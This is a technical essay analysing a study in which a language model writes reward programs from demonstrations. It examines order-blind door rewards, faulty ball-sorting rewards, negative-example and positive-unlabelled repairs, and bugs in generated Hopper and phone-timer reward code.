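A random agent is unlikely to supply one. It has to reach both doors, face each of them and choose the right action there. That same action also closes a door that is already open, as the Farama Foundation's *Open Doors Order* page documents for a sibling level, so the agent can easily undo its own progress. Suppose it nevertheless opens both doors in the wrong order in 1% of episodes. The chance that eight random trajectories include at least one such case is

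1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. At a rate of 0.1% the chance is 0.8%, and at 5% it is 34%. With the 1% rate, it would take 299 random trajectories to have a 95% chance of including one.

Sapora and colleagues don't report the actual rate, but their test results suggest that it was low. The level is roughly symmetrical, so a random agent that sometimes opened both doors should have used the correct order about as often as the wrong one. The correct order ends the episode in a state that looks just like the end of a demonstration, but that state would be labeled negative because a random agent produced it. Even the true success test could not then score every expert state above every negative one. The level has about 500 negative trajectories, so a separation accuracy of exactly 1.0 implies that the random agent hardly ever opened both doors in either order. Rounding could hide a few cases,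 since those trajectories may contain up to 50,000 states, and so could a filter that removed successful episodes. If the agent did hardly ever open both doors, the test set was no better than the training set at exposing a program that ignores their order.

### The demonstrations did contain the answer

Sapora and colleagues conclude that GRACE can misinterpret an agent's intent "based on expert demonstrations alone". They are right about GRACE, but they underestimate the demonstrations, which contain evidence of the order that GRACE's score doesn't use.

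In the early code, the middle room is four cells wide. Suppose both doors are in the agent's row, and the agent starts in the third column from the left, facing right. The expert turns around (two actions), walks two cells, opens the red door, turns around again, walks three cells and opens the blue door, which takes 11 actions. Opening the blue door first would take only eight, because the agent would walk one cell, open the blue door, turn around once, walk three cells and open the red door. If the expert cared only about having both doors open, the longer route would be a mistake.

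This is the same kind of evidence as the corridor recording that starts in cell 4. Because the starting position is random, around half the demonstrations should begin closer to the blue door. If exactly half do, the chance that none of eight demonstrations does is 1 in 256. The scripted bot that produced the demonstrations solves the levels optimally, so a single detour shows that a reward for two open doors is wrong.

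The classical IRL objective would therefore rule out OrderBlind without any negative examples, because another policy would earn more than the expert under that reward. This test requires finding the best policy for each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation when the search produces 2,000 of them. It also assumes that the expert takes the shortest route, which is safe to assume of a scripted bot but much less so of a person.

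The language model could have made the inference itself. Its first prompt contains sample expert trajectories in full, and the red door opens first in all of them. But if it did so and wrote OrderAware, the program would get no credit for capturing the order.

### What a success rate of 1.00 can hide

Agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded in every test episode on OpenTwoDoors. They succeeded 98% of the time on OpenRedBlueDoors, which is the same level with fixed colours in the early code. How often the program gives a reward determines whether these results prove that the final programs took the order into account.

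OrderBlind, as written above, gives a reward of 1 in every state where both doors are open. An agent that opens the doors in the correct order gets this reward once, because the episode then ends, but an agent that opens them in reverse order keeps getting it because the episode continues. Sapora and colleagues trained with a limit of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.999. If both routes take 12 steps, the returns are as follows.

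| Reward program | Red, then blue | Blue, then red, then stand still |
|---|---|---|
| OrderBlind, paying in every state | 0.99 | 84 |
| OrderBlind, paying only once | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OrderAware | 0.99 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the first of these rewards would open the blue door, open the red door and stay there until time ran out. Its measured success would be close to zero, so the reported success of 1.00 is good evidence that the reward program was not of this kind, at least if the 2025 release of Minigrid also lets the episode continue after the doors are opened in the wrong order.

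It is much weaker evidence against an order-blind program that gives its reward only once, which a programmer can write by adding one stored flag. Both orders then have almost the same return. Even a route three steps shorter adds only about 0.003 at this discount factor, so an agent that happens to learn the correct order early in training has little incentive to change, and would keep succeeding in every episode under a faulty reward. An agent that learned the reverse order might also score well, because it has 88 steps left after collecting its reward and nothing more to gain, and the early checker records a success if the agent happens to face the blue door again.

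Sapora and colleagues don't say whether the program behind the 1.00 result needed a repair. They say that either adding a relevant negative trajectory or using all learner states as negatives would work. Their BabyAI experiments didn't add learner states, so the second repair can't explain the result if the setup was the same throughout. Someone may have added a wrong-order trajectory by hand, or the search may have found an order-checking program without either repair. A program that ignores order may also have trained a successful agent by luck.

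In another experiment, Sapora and colleagues use OpenTwoDoors to illustrate reward shaping. The agent learned poorly from the first version of the program and much better after the model had revised it over several generations. They describe the first reward as "correct but unshaped" and say it left the agent stuck in a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that no small change improves. But an agent that opens the blue door first and then waits would look stuck as well. The success rate alone can't show whether a reward is hard to learn from or specifies the wrong task.

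The reshaping might not have corrected the order either. In this step the model is given complete demonstrations and has to make the reward rise steadily along them. A program that gives 0.5 for each open door already does this, since its reward goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as the expert proceeds, but the reward rises in the same way when the agent opens the doors in reverse order. The study doesn't report which door the trained agents opened first, which would be a direct check.

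### Two balls in the wrong rooms

In SortColors, a door connects two rooms, and each ball starts in the room where the other belongs. The instruction tells the agent to put the red ball in the right-hand room "and" the blue ball in the left-hand one. BabyAI's instruction language uses "then" or "after you" when order matters, according to the Farama Foundation's *Boss Level* page. The agent may therefore move the balls in either order, and only their final places matter.

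That makes the cause of the error different from the one in OpenTwoDoors. The last state of a demonstration shows exactly where both balls are, so the final-state labels lose nothing important. A correct program needs no memory:

```python
class RightRooms:
    def reward_fn(self, state):
        return float(room_of(state, "red") == "right"
                     and room_of(state, "blue") == "left")
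```

The faulty program is actually the more complicated one. A ball lying on the floor looks the same whether or not the agent has ever touched it, so a program that rewards picking up and dropping has to keep a record of both events:

```python
class PickAndDrop:
    def __init__(self):
        self.held, self.dropped = set(), set()

    def reward_fn(self, state):
        for ball in ("red", "blue"):
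            if not on_grid(state, ball):
                self.held.add(ball)
            elif ball in self.held:
                self.dropped.add(ball)
        return float(len(self.dropped) == 2)
```

Here a ball that disappears from the grid is one the agent is carrying. This is a reconstruction, since Sapora and colleagues don't print the code, but any program that fits their description must do something similar. So simplicity can't explain this error as it might explain the one with the two doors. One possible reason is that the prompt asks the model to reward intermediate progress, and picking up and dropping are the most noticeable events in the recordings.

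The negatives don't expose the mistake, because a random agent would have to find a ball, pick it up, drop it, get through the door and do the same with the other ball. If that never happens in the dataset, PickAndDrop and RightRooms both separate the data perfectly. To tell them apart, the dataset needs a negative example in which the agent picks up and drops both balls but leaves at least one in the wrong room.

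An agent trained on PickAndDrop would have a clear incentive to pick up the nearer ball, drop it on the spot, walk through the door and do the same with the other ball. This shortcut is always shorter than the real task because it takes only one trip between the rooms. The real task takes at least two, since the agent has to carry one ball over and bring the other back. In the two-door task, by contrast, the correct order is sometimes also the shortest route, so an agent may follow it by coincidence.

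On this level, policy success could not reveal such a fault, because it was 0.00 even with the true reward. How often the trained agents picked up and dropped each ball would have been more informative. Frequent drops in the wrong rooms would point to a fault in the reward, while agents that never touched a ball would suggest that the task was too hard to explore.

The eight demonstrations also fit a reading that neither program captures. Since every episode starts with the balls in the wrong rooms, the expert might want each ball to change rooms, whatever its colour. A program based on that reading would give correct rewards in every episode of SortColors. But if the red ball started in the right-hand room, where it belongs, the program would reward the agent for taking it out.

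## Negative examples and learner states: how far the repairs go

Sapora and colleagues write that both errors "can be easily fixed" by adding a relevant negative trajectory or by treating every learner state as negative. They report no measurements from before or after either repair, so the claim rests on reasoning about what each would do. They also left learner data out of the BabyAI runs, saying it wasn't necessary to recover the best reward, which is odd given that they name it as a fix for two BabyAI levels.

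### One attempt in the wrong order

Suppose someone records an attempt that opens the blue door and then the red one, and adds it to the negative examples. Of the three programs in the previous section, only OrderBlind rewards the attempt's last state, so the three no longer tie and OrderBlind ranks last.

The margin is small, however. Eight random trajectories of 100 steps give 800 negative states, and a twelve-step attempt in the wrong order adds 12, of which only the last has both doors open. If separation accuracy is the share of negative states that score below the expert's, OrderBlind drops from 100% to 99.9%, which still rounds to 1.00. Under the logarithmic fitness, with the 1/3 used earlier for the corridor, OrderBlind falls behind OrderAware by about 0.001. Changing OrderBlind's rewards from 1 and 0 to 5 and −5 would raise its fitness by more than a thousand times that gap. The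 same change to OrderAware would restore its lead, but for many generations the search could be choosing programs for the size of their rewards.

The prompt probably contributes more to the repair than the score does. It lists the examples that a program scored badly, and for OrderBlind that list now has exactly one entry, a complete attempt with the doors in the wrong order and a high reward at the end. A competent programmer would identify the problem at once, and a recent language model very likely would too.

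This negative example doesn't rule out FacingBlue. To do that, someone has to add an attempt that opens the blue door, opens the red door and then returns to the blue door. The early BabyAI checker counts that attempt as a success, and whoever labels it has to decide whether the demonstrator would agree. The demonstrations can't answer that question because the expert never does this.

SortColors needs two near-misses, one attempt with only the red ball in the right room and another with only the blue ball in the right room. An attempt that drops both balls in the wrong rooms would rule out PickAndDrop, but a program that checks only the red ball would still separate the data perfectly. In general, each condition needs a negative example that breaks it and satisfies the others.

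The main limit of the repair is that someone has to know, or at least suspect, the missing condition before they can record an attempt that breaks it. A person who knows that the order matters could also tell the model so, or add the check to the program by hand. OpenMatchingDoor would have been a good test, since agents trained with its reward program do much worse than agents trained with the true reward. Sapora and colleagues don't report trying the obvious near-miss, an attempt that opens a door of the wrong colour.

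### More random negatives

The study's only experiment on negative examples varies their number. The table gives average test accuracy over the 20 BabyAI levels.

| Negative trajectories | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

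Demonstrations clearly matter more than random negative trajectories. With eight demonstrations, going from one negative trajectory to eight raises accuracy from 0.95 to 1.00. With one demonstration, accuracy goes from 0.61 to 0.59, dipping to 0.46 in between. The grid has no error bars, and a dip of that size suggests a good deal of noise.

These negatives all come from a random agent, so they vary in number but are nearly all of the same kind. The grid shows how many easy failures a model needs, but not what a near-miss would add. A small experiment on OpenTwoDoors could test the repair. One would count how often the search returns a program that ignores order, add a single wrong-order attempt, run the search again and check the results on held-out near-misses.

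### Everything the learner does

The second repair doesn't require anyone to guess the missing condition, because an agent trained on OrderBlind exposes the fault by exploiting it. The blue door is closer in roughly half the layouts, and there the agent learns to open it first. The repair then adds the agent's attempts to the negative examples. OrderBlind now gives a high reward to many negative examples, which counts strongly against it in the search.

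Some of the learner's attempts are correct but still labeled as negative examples. Let q be the share of attempts that open the doors in the right order and w the share that open them in the wrong order. The true reward disagrees with the labels on q of the attempts, and the order-blind reward disagrees on q + w. OrderAware therefore still matches the labels better, by w, but a program that depends on some accidental habit of the expert can match them better than either.

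One such habit is speed. The scripted bot takes the shortest route, while an agent in training wanders. A reward program can count steps, so it could return 0 for any attempt longer than the longest demonstration. In a hypothetical set of 100 learner attempts, 30 open both doors in the right order, 50 open them in the wrong order, and 20 leave a door shut. One in five of the attempts that open both doors is within the step limit.

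| Program | Right-order attempts given 1 (of 30) | Wrong-order attempts given 1 (of 50) | Disagreements with the "negative" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrderAware | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| OrderBlind | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| OrderBlind with a step limit | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| OrderAware with a step limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The order-blind program with a step limit still ignores the order, but it beats the correct reward whenever s(q + w) is less than q, where s is the share of attempts within the limit. The best of the four programs requires the correct order, but it gives no reward to four out of five correct attempts, which makes it a poor reward for training.

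Held-out demonstrations offer some protection. If no two demonstrations have the same length, a new one has a 1 in 9 chance of being longer than the longest of eight, so a limit set at the longest length would reject about 11% of held-out demonstrations. A slightly looser limit would pass this check.

The problem grows as the learner improves. When every attempt succeeds, q is 1 and w is 0, and the correct reward does exactly as badly as OrderBlind on the new data. But GRACE keeps the negatives from earlier rounds, so old attempts in the wrong order would still count against OrderBlind.

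### Ten rounds on the simulated robots

Only the MuJoCo experiments used learner data, in the ten rounds of searching and training described earlier. After each round, Sapora and colleagues revised the reward only if it scored the agent's new trajectories badly.

This condition avoids needless changes to a reward that still separates the expert's trajectories from the learner's. But it can't distinguish a faulty reward from a learner that has become good, because in both cases the new trajectories earn high rewards, the fitness falls and the search starts again. On a task like OpenTwoDoors, the search would start revising a correct reward as soon as the agent learned the task.

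There is no single-round run for comparison, so we don't know how much the learner data contributed to the robots' returns. The tasks also have no hidden condition, such as an order of doors. The results show that the loop can run for ten rounds without ruining the reward, but not that it corrects a misread intention.

### False negatives in adversarial imitation

Researchers met the same labelling problem years earlier in adversarial imitation, where the discriminator always treats the learner's behaviour as negative. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL learned to lift a red block but failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the table, because the discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 demonstrations. GAIL with an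 added early-stopping rule did much better when the learner's episodes began from those same positions, which supports this explanation.

They tried two remedies. The first ends the learner's episodes early, before successful behaviour fills the negative data. The second takes the opening frames of expert and learner episodes, before any of the task has been done, and penalises the discriminator if it can tell them apart. This second check would be easy to apply to reward programs. It would catch a program that recognises particular layouts, but not the step limit, which has no effect in the opening frames.

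A more recent case, closer to the step limit, comes from *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot controls a peg that plays a ball. According to the paper, the expert's actions range up to about 0.2 metres per second and the learner's up to 1.0, so a GAIL discriminator may have told them apart by the size of their actions alone. The learner played poorly, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

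The best measurement of the damage comes from BabyAI. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) gave GAIL's discriminator a memory so that it could judge whole trajectories. They compared ordinary GAIL with a version that used the true success test only to remove the learner's successes from the negative examples. The table gives success rates in per cent with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried. The last column is their method, described below.

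| Level | Demonstrations (approx.) | Copying the expert's actions | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | GAIL, fake instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1,950 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| PickupLoc | 5,530 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PutNextLocal | 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |

Removing the mislabelled successes nearly doubles GAIL's success rate on GoToLocal and more than doubles it on PutNextLocal. This is strong evidence that the wrong labels seriously harm a neural discriminator. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on reward programs, but it may be smaller, because a short program has less room to memorise layouts and an engineer who reads one will notice a step limit.

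Filtering with the true success test is only a diagnostic, because anyone who has that test doesn't need to infer a reward. In BabyAI, an episode that stops before time runs out must have succeeded, so success can be identified without the test, but few real tasks would allow this.

### Leaving the learner's attempts unlabelled

The usual recommendation is to treat the learner's attempts as unlabelled rather than negative. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes treating all unlabelled data as negative as a source of systematic bias against the true positives. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied PU learning to rewards, with demonstrations as the positives and the learner's attempts as the unlabelled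 set.

The method needs an estimate, η, of the share of the learner's attempts that succeed. For a program that outputs only 1 or 0, let E be the share of demonstrations to which it gives 1 and L the share of learner attempts. Its estimated error is

η(1 − E) + max(0, L − ηE).

The first term counts successes that the program rejects. In the second, L includes both the learner's successes and its failures. If the program scores those successes as it scores demonstrations, subtracting ηE removes them and leaves the failures that wrongly get a 1. The maximum keeps this quantity from falling below zero, since an error rate can't be negative.

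All four door programs give 1 to every demonstration, so E is 1 and the formula reduces to max(0, L − η). In the example above, the correct value of η is 0.3.

| Program | L | Estimated error, η = 0.1 | Estimated error, η = 0.3 | Estimated error, η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrderAware | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| OrderBlind | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| OrderBlind with a step limit | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
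| OrderAware with a step limit | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct η, plain OrderBlind is ruled out and the true reward no longer loses to the two programs with a step limit, but it only ties with them. The assumption behind the subtraction fails here because the learner's successes are slower than the demonstrations. If η is too low, the programs with a step limit win again, and if it is too high, every program looks perfect.

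Xu and Denil found the same sensitivity in practice. On a task where a simulated arm lifts an object, the discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was low and everything as a success when it was high. A value of 0.5, chosen by trial, worked best. They held η fixed, though they acknowledge that it should rise as the learner improves. With η at 0.5, the learner came close to the expert on lifting and clearly beat GAIL on stacking, a harder task. GAIL's discriminator gradually stopped recognising held-out demonstrations, while the PU version kept recognising all of them.

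Other versions of the idea suit different data. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture, for cases where the demonstrators make mistakes. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) trains a rough classifier, then retrains using only the trajectories that look least like the expert's as "safe" negatives. This filter would be a bad choice for the two doors because an attempt in the wrong order looks much like a demonstration. It would tend to throw out these near-misses and keep the aimless wandering, which OrderBlind already scores correctly.

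### Near-misses from changed instructions

Another way to get reliable negatives is to keep a trajectory and change its instruction. A recording of an agent going to the yellow key becomes a negative example when paired with the instruction to go to the green ball. Żołna and colleagues applied this method to the learner's trajectories and added a second discriminator that learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The last column of the BabyAI table shows the results. On PutNextLocal, the combination beat even the version with access to the true success test.

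However, most randomly chosen instructions are too easy to reject. If the two doors always differ in colour, six colours give 30 possible instructions for OpenTwoDoors. Of the 29 that are false for a given demonstration, only the one that names the same doors in reverse order can expose a program that checks the colours but ignores the order.

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, therefore choose false instructions that are similar to the true one, but not so similar that they might mean the same thing. They work with robot models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. When they replace both the instruction and the movement, the new pair may be valid, so they leave it unlabelled and use the PU correction. Success rose from 0.17 for the strongest baseline to 0.46 in one set of tests with changed tasks, and from 0.19 to 0.51 in another with changed object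 positions. It fell slightly in a few others.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) applied a language-based version to videos of real robots. They paired each successful video with new instructions that it fails or narrowly fails to satisfy, and cut videos short to show partial progress. This produced 54,135 examples, and people checked those in the test set. Two models trained on the data ranked first and fourth of 22 at scoring robot videos. Both studies train neural rewards, so they support the idea but don't show that it works for rewards written as code.

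Swapping the colours in the instruction should work for the two doors, provided that the reward program receives the instruction. A demonstration of "open the red door, then the blue door" becomes a negative example when paired with the swapped instruction. OrderBlind gives this pair a 1, which exposes its error without anyone having to record a new attempt. Swapping the colours in SortColors would expose PickAndDrop in the same way.

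Żołna and colleagues anticipated that a discriminator may spot a false instruction from the first frame, without looking at what the agent does. In the early code for OpenTwoDoors, the first-named door is always on the left. After the names are swapped, it is on the right, so a program could reject the pair for that reason and still ignore the order in which the agent opens the doors. Mirroring the whole grid as well would remove the clue, and the result would be indistinguishable from a real attempt in the wrong order. Swapping names also fails when order doesn't matter. "Open the red door and the blue door" means the same thing with the names swapped, so a negative label would teach a condition the demonstrator never intended.

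### Reshaping the reward

GRACE's third way to change a reward is to reshape it by asking the model for a version that rises steadily along the demonstrations. The improvement on OpenTwoDoors is good evidence that this makes a reward easier to learn from. But reshaping adds no negative examples, so it gives the search no new evidence for selecting a program that accounts for the order. If the original reward specifies the wrong task, reshaping could make the agent learn that task faster.

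A reward that rises steadily along the demonstrations can introduce a new fault, because an agent may earn more by stopping partway than by finishing. Suppose a program gives 0.5 in every state with one door open and 1 when both are open, and the expert opens the doors at steps 5 and 12. With Sapora and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999 and limit of 100 steps, the expert's return is about 4.5, while an agent that opens the red door and then stands still gets about 46. Their reshaped program evidently avoided this fault, since the agent trained on it finished the task. The BabyAI program that gives 100 for success also avoids it, since its shaping of at most 0.5 per step adds up to no more than 50 over an episode.

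Running the reshaped program on a single attempt in the wrong order would show whether it had captured the order.

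## Reading the generated code: the hopping robot and the phone timer

Someone has to suspect that a condition is missing before they can record a near-miss that violates it. Reading the reward program is an easy way to spot possible omissions. Sapora and colleagues present this as one of the main advantages of code over neural networks, writing that the reward "can be inspected and verified". Their appendix contains two complete programs, one for the Hopper robot and one for setting a timer on a phone. They don't report testing whether people who read such programs find the faults, but anyone can try it on these two.

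### Hopper: a goal made of numbered features

Hopper has to move forward by hopping on its one leg. The program is 37 lines long and never mentions hopping, height or speed. It adds up terms for nine numbered features, and the comments justify most of these terms by the sign the feature usually has in expert or learner states.

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists what each feature measures. Sapora and colleagues ran the task in Brax, a different physics engine, so the table relies on Brax keeping the features in the same order.

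| Feature | What it measures | Effect on the reward, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Height of the torso | −2 above zero, −2.5 below |
| 1 | Angle of the torso | −2 above zero, −2.5 below |
| 2, 3, 4 | Angles of the thigh, leg and foot joints | −1 above zero |
| 5 | Forward velocity | +3 above zero, −1 below |
| 6 | Vertical velocity | −1 above zero |
| 7, 10 | Angular velocity of the torso and the foot joint | −1 above zero |
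| 8, 9 | Angular velocity of the thigh and leg joints | None |

The benchmark's own reward is a fixed amount for every step on which the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for using large torques. The program captures the forward-speed term, since forward velocity has the largest weight. A reader needs the feature list to see this, because the code alone doesn't show that the robot is supposed to go anywhere.

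The comments on feature 0 are also wrong. They describe a "bonus" for negative values, a penalty for positive ones, and a further small penalty to keep the bonus from growing too large. Sapora and colleagues don't remark on this, but adding up the three terms shows that the bonus doesn't exist. For a value x, the code computes

2·min(0, x) − 2·max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, −x).

| Value of feature 0 | "Bonus" | Penalty | Further penalty | Total |
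|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The smaller of 0 and a negative number is the negative number, so multiplying it by 2 lowers the reward. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5, more than the 2 for a value of +1. Feature 1 has the same mistake, so someone who read only the comments would get the sign wrong on two of the nine features.

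How much this matters depends on whether the program receives raw measurements, which the code doesn't show. If it does, feature 0 can't be negative while the robot is upright. According to the Farama Foundation, the robot by default counts as healthy only while its torso is higher than 0.7. A robot that stands still at the starting height of 1.25, with every other feature at zero, would then get −2.5 at each step, or −2,500 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. It would have to move forward at more than 0.83 metres per second to get a positive reward. A slower robot would get a higher total by falling over at once, because a fall ends the episode by default.

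Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards evidently didn't settle for that, because they reached at least 95% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. Perhaps they learned to move fast enough early on, or perhaps Sapora and colleagues rescaled the features first, which they don't mention. If they subtracted the average from each feature, zero would stand for the average height, and the term would penalise any departure from it. That is a sensible rule for a robot that has to stay upright, and it would also explain the comment that expert values are typically negative. They also don't say whether this program produced the reported scores.

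The forward velocity term also rewards rocking in place. A robot that rocks forward and back at one metre per second gets +3 half of the time and −1 the other half, an average of +1 per step, while its true forward reward averages zero. Hopping steadily forward at the same speed gets +3 per step, so the fault shouldn't change which policy is best, but an agent could get stuck rocking before it learns to hop.

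The comments label high values of several features a "learner indicator". This matches the fitness score, which favours programs that describe how the expert's data differ from the data collected so far. If the learner had made different mistakes, the program would probably have penalised different joints.

### The timer: full reward for the right digits

The timer program is easier to follow because Android's description of the screen contains words. The program first extracts the requested duration from the instruction. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the Timer tab is open and up to 0.7 more as the leading digits match the request. If the agent is typing 16 minutes 35 seconds, the reward is 0.375 after the first digit, 0.55 after the second, 0.725 after the third, and 100 after the fourth.

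According to a comment at that point, the right digits count as success whether the timer hasn't started or is already running. The model evidently detected the ambiguity and resolved it by accepting both cases. Inspection is especially useful here because the person who wanted the timer can read the comment and disagree.

Whether the agent should start the timer depends on who is asking. Sapora and colleagues took their demonstrations from people carrying out requests such as "set a timer 6 hours from now". Someone who asks for that in ordinary use wants the timer to run, but Sapora and colleagues don't say whether the people in the recordings pressed start. The agent then trained on tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. H Company's *Android World Task*, a step-by-step record of an agent's attempt, shows the instruction for the AndroidWorld timer task, which is to set a timer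 for 16 minutes and 35 seconds and ends "Do not start the timer." The reward program checks the instruction only for a duration, so the rewards would be exactly the same if that last sentence told the agent to start the timer.

Starting the timer by accident is a realistic mistake. In the recorded attempt, the agent types the digits, finds the timer running, pauses it and resets it.

The program does discourage this mistake, though apparently not by design. It contains a function that detects a running timer by looking for a Pause button, but no other line calls it. It also contains a flag that would keep the reward at 100 after the first success, but no line sets it. As a result, the reward falls once a running timer has counted down by a second, and at 16:34 it is back to 0.725. An agent can keep collecting 100 by leaving the timer stopped. This suits the benchmark task, but it is the opposite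 of what the people in the recordings intended if they did want a running timer.

The most serious fault is in how the program reads the time. Its first text pattern matches a number, the word "minutes", another number and the word "seconds". If the screen text is "6 hours 5 minutes 0 seconds", the pattern skips "6 hours" and matches "5 minutes 0 seconds", because it can match anywhere in the text. The function then returns zero hours, five minutes and zero seconds without trying the later patterns that can handle hours.

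The table gives the rewards that follow from tracing the code by hand, with the Timer tab open.

| Instruction | Time shown on the screen | Reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes 35 seconds, do not start | 00h 16m 35s, stopped | 100 | Yes |
| 16 minutes 35 seconds, do not start | 16 minutes 35 seconds, running | 100 | No |
| 5 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes 0 seconds | 100 | No |
| 6 hours 5 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes 0 seconds | 0.2 | No |
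| 1 hour 30 min | 01h 00m 00s | 100 | No |
| Half an hour | 00h 01m 00s | 100 | No |

The last two errors are in how the program reads the instruction. It recognises the abbreviation "min" only if it has found no other duration, so "1 hour 30 min" becomes one hour. If the instruction contains no digits, the program defaults to one minute.

These faults may have done little harm in the experiment. In H Company's record, the entry screen shows the time in the compact form "00h 00m 00s", which the program reads correctly, and the benchmark's instruction spells out its units. The long form would cause trouble only if it also appeared in the screen's description.

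The reported separation accuracy of 1.0 doesn't show that the program reads the time correctly. If the phone did describe the six-hour timer as "6 hours 0 minutes 0 seconds", the program would read this as zero and give the demonstration 0.2 for having the Timer tab open. A typical calculator screen scores 0, so accuracy would stay perfect even though the program had misread every such demonstration. The negatives came from other apps, whereas a single near-miss with the wrong number of hours would have tested the time pattern directly.

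### What the names contribute

The biggest difference between the two programs is whether the goal appears in the code. The timer program has comments that name the app and the task, and functions with names such as "timer tab selected", while the Hopper program contains only statistics. The same search method produced both, but the timer data included labelled buttons and an instruction, and the model had probably seen the app many times in training. This makes it hard to tell how much of the timer's goal the model inferred from the recordings.

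*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to separating the two. (A POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a task in which the agent sees only part of the state.) In their system, a language model reads a small set of recordings and writes a program that simulates the whole environment, including its reward. In a side experiment, they gave the model only sequences of actions and observations. They removed the environment's name, its description, the rewards and the signal that an episode had ended, and replaced the names of the observation types with a generic label. They then asked the model to describe the states, actions and objects in seven environments, using three sets of recordings for each.

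In a block-stacking task, the model worked out in every run that there were six blocks in stacks and which actions picked them up and put them down. In a grid world with a locked door, it usually identified the key, the door and the action that opens it. But in another grid world it never recognised lava as a hazard, and it often confused the agent with the goal or the scenery. It never identified Minesweeper, even with the original names restored. Its guesses ranged from card matching to an abstract puzzle with tokens.

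This fits the idea that it is easier to learn from recordings how a world works than what someone wants in it, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. Six and colleagues asked about structure, not about the demonstrator's purpose, and the Minesweeper recordings came from an agent that clicked at random, so there was no purpose to find. The researchers judged the answers by eye and warn that only the block task, which they implemented themselves, supports the claim that the model wasn't recalling an environment from its training data.

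In their block task, a gripper that tries to move past the end of the row stays where it is. None of the 780 recorded steps shows this, because the demonstrator never wastes a move, so a program in which the gripper reappears at the other end fits the recordings just as well. By the end of the search on the recordings, eight of ten runs had the correct rule and two had the wrong one. Since the recordings fit both rules, the eight correct runs probably reflect the language model's prior. The agent solved no episodes when it planned with the wrong rule and 95% when it planned with an exact program. The order of the two doors is a similar case, except that the recordings contain indirect evidence of it, which GRACE's score doesn't take into account.

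Six and colleagues also measured how much the written description of the block task contributed. With the full prompt, 18 of 50 programs matched the environment exactly. When they replaced the description with a neutral sentence, only 1 of 10 did, and 7 failed to run. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but it is plausible that the description helps. Sapora and colleagues could run a similar test on the timer by replacing the screen's words with arbitrary codes and withholding the instruction.

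### What a reader can catch

Reading the code is a good way to find comments that contradict it, parts that never run, and inputs that the program mishandles. Reading the two programs revealed all three problems without any training or new data. It is much less reliable for finding missing conditions. A reader who knows that the red door must open first will see the fault in OrderBlind within seconds, but anyone else will find a short, clear program that appears correct. Verifying a program requires a statement of what it should do, and if the demonstrator had written one, there would be little left to infer from the demonstrations.

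A reader also can't easily tell which faults matter. Six and colleagues found that half of their programs for a grid with lava were wrong, usually because they treated lava as a wall instead of something that ends the episode. Agents that planned with the wrong programs did nearly as well as the rest (0.457 against 0.514), since a good plan avoids lava under either rule. The gripper error in the block task looks no more serious in the code, but it ruined every episode in which it occurred.

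The researchers found these errors by running the programs, not by reading them. They compared each program with the true environment on all 423,360 combinations of state and action in the block task. Few users of inferred rewards have a true version to compare with, but they could run two candidate programs on the same cases and look at where the rewards differ. For OrderBlind and OrderAware, one such case is an attempt that opens the blue door first. The search rates the two programs equally, but the demonstrator could look at that attempt and say which reward is right. This requires someone or something to generate the attempt, and at least one candidate to contain the right condition.

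*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) had already applied a related idea to rewards that aren't code. Its example is a self-driving car that learns from a driver who stops for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own, so the car may learn a reward that ignores dogs. A tester picks a familiar situation, such as a person with two dogs, and asks for an explanation of the reward there, which lists how much each feature contributes. If "dog" has almost no weight, the tester can reject the reward without having thought of a stray dog. The system then offers explanations from other candidate rewards, the tester picks the better one, and the system updates its estimate of the reward.

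When a reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are the explanation, so one fully correct explanation from the tester determines the reward. Choosing between pairs takes longer. If each choice halves the candidates on average, removing a share p of them takes log₂(1/(1 − p)) choices, or about seven for 99%. This estimate assumes that the pairs are random, and Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they may not be.

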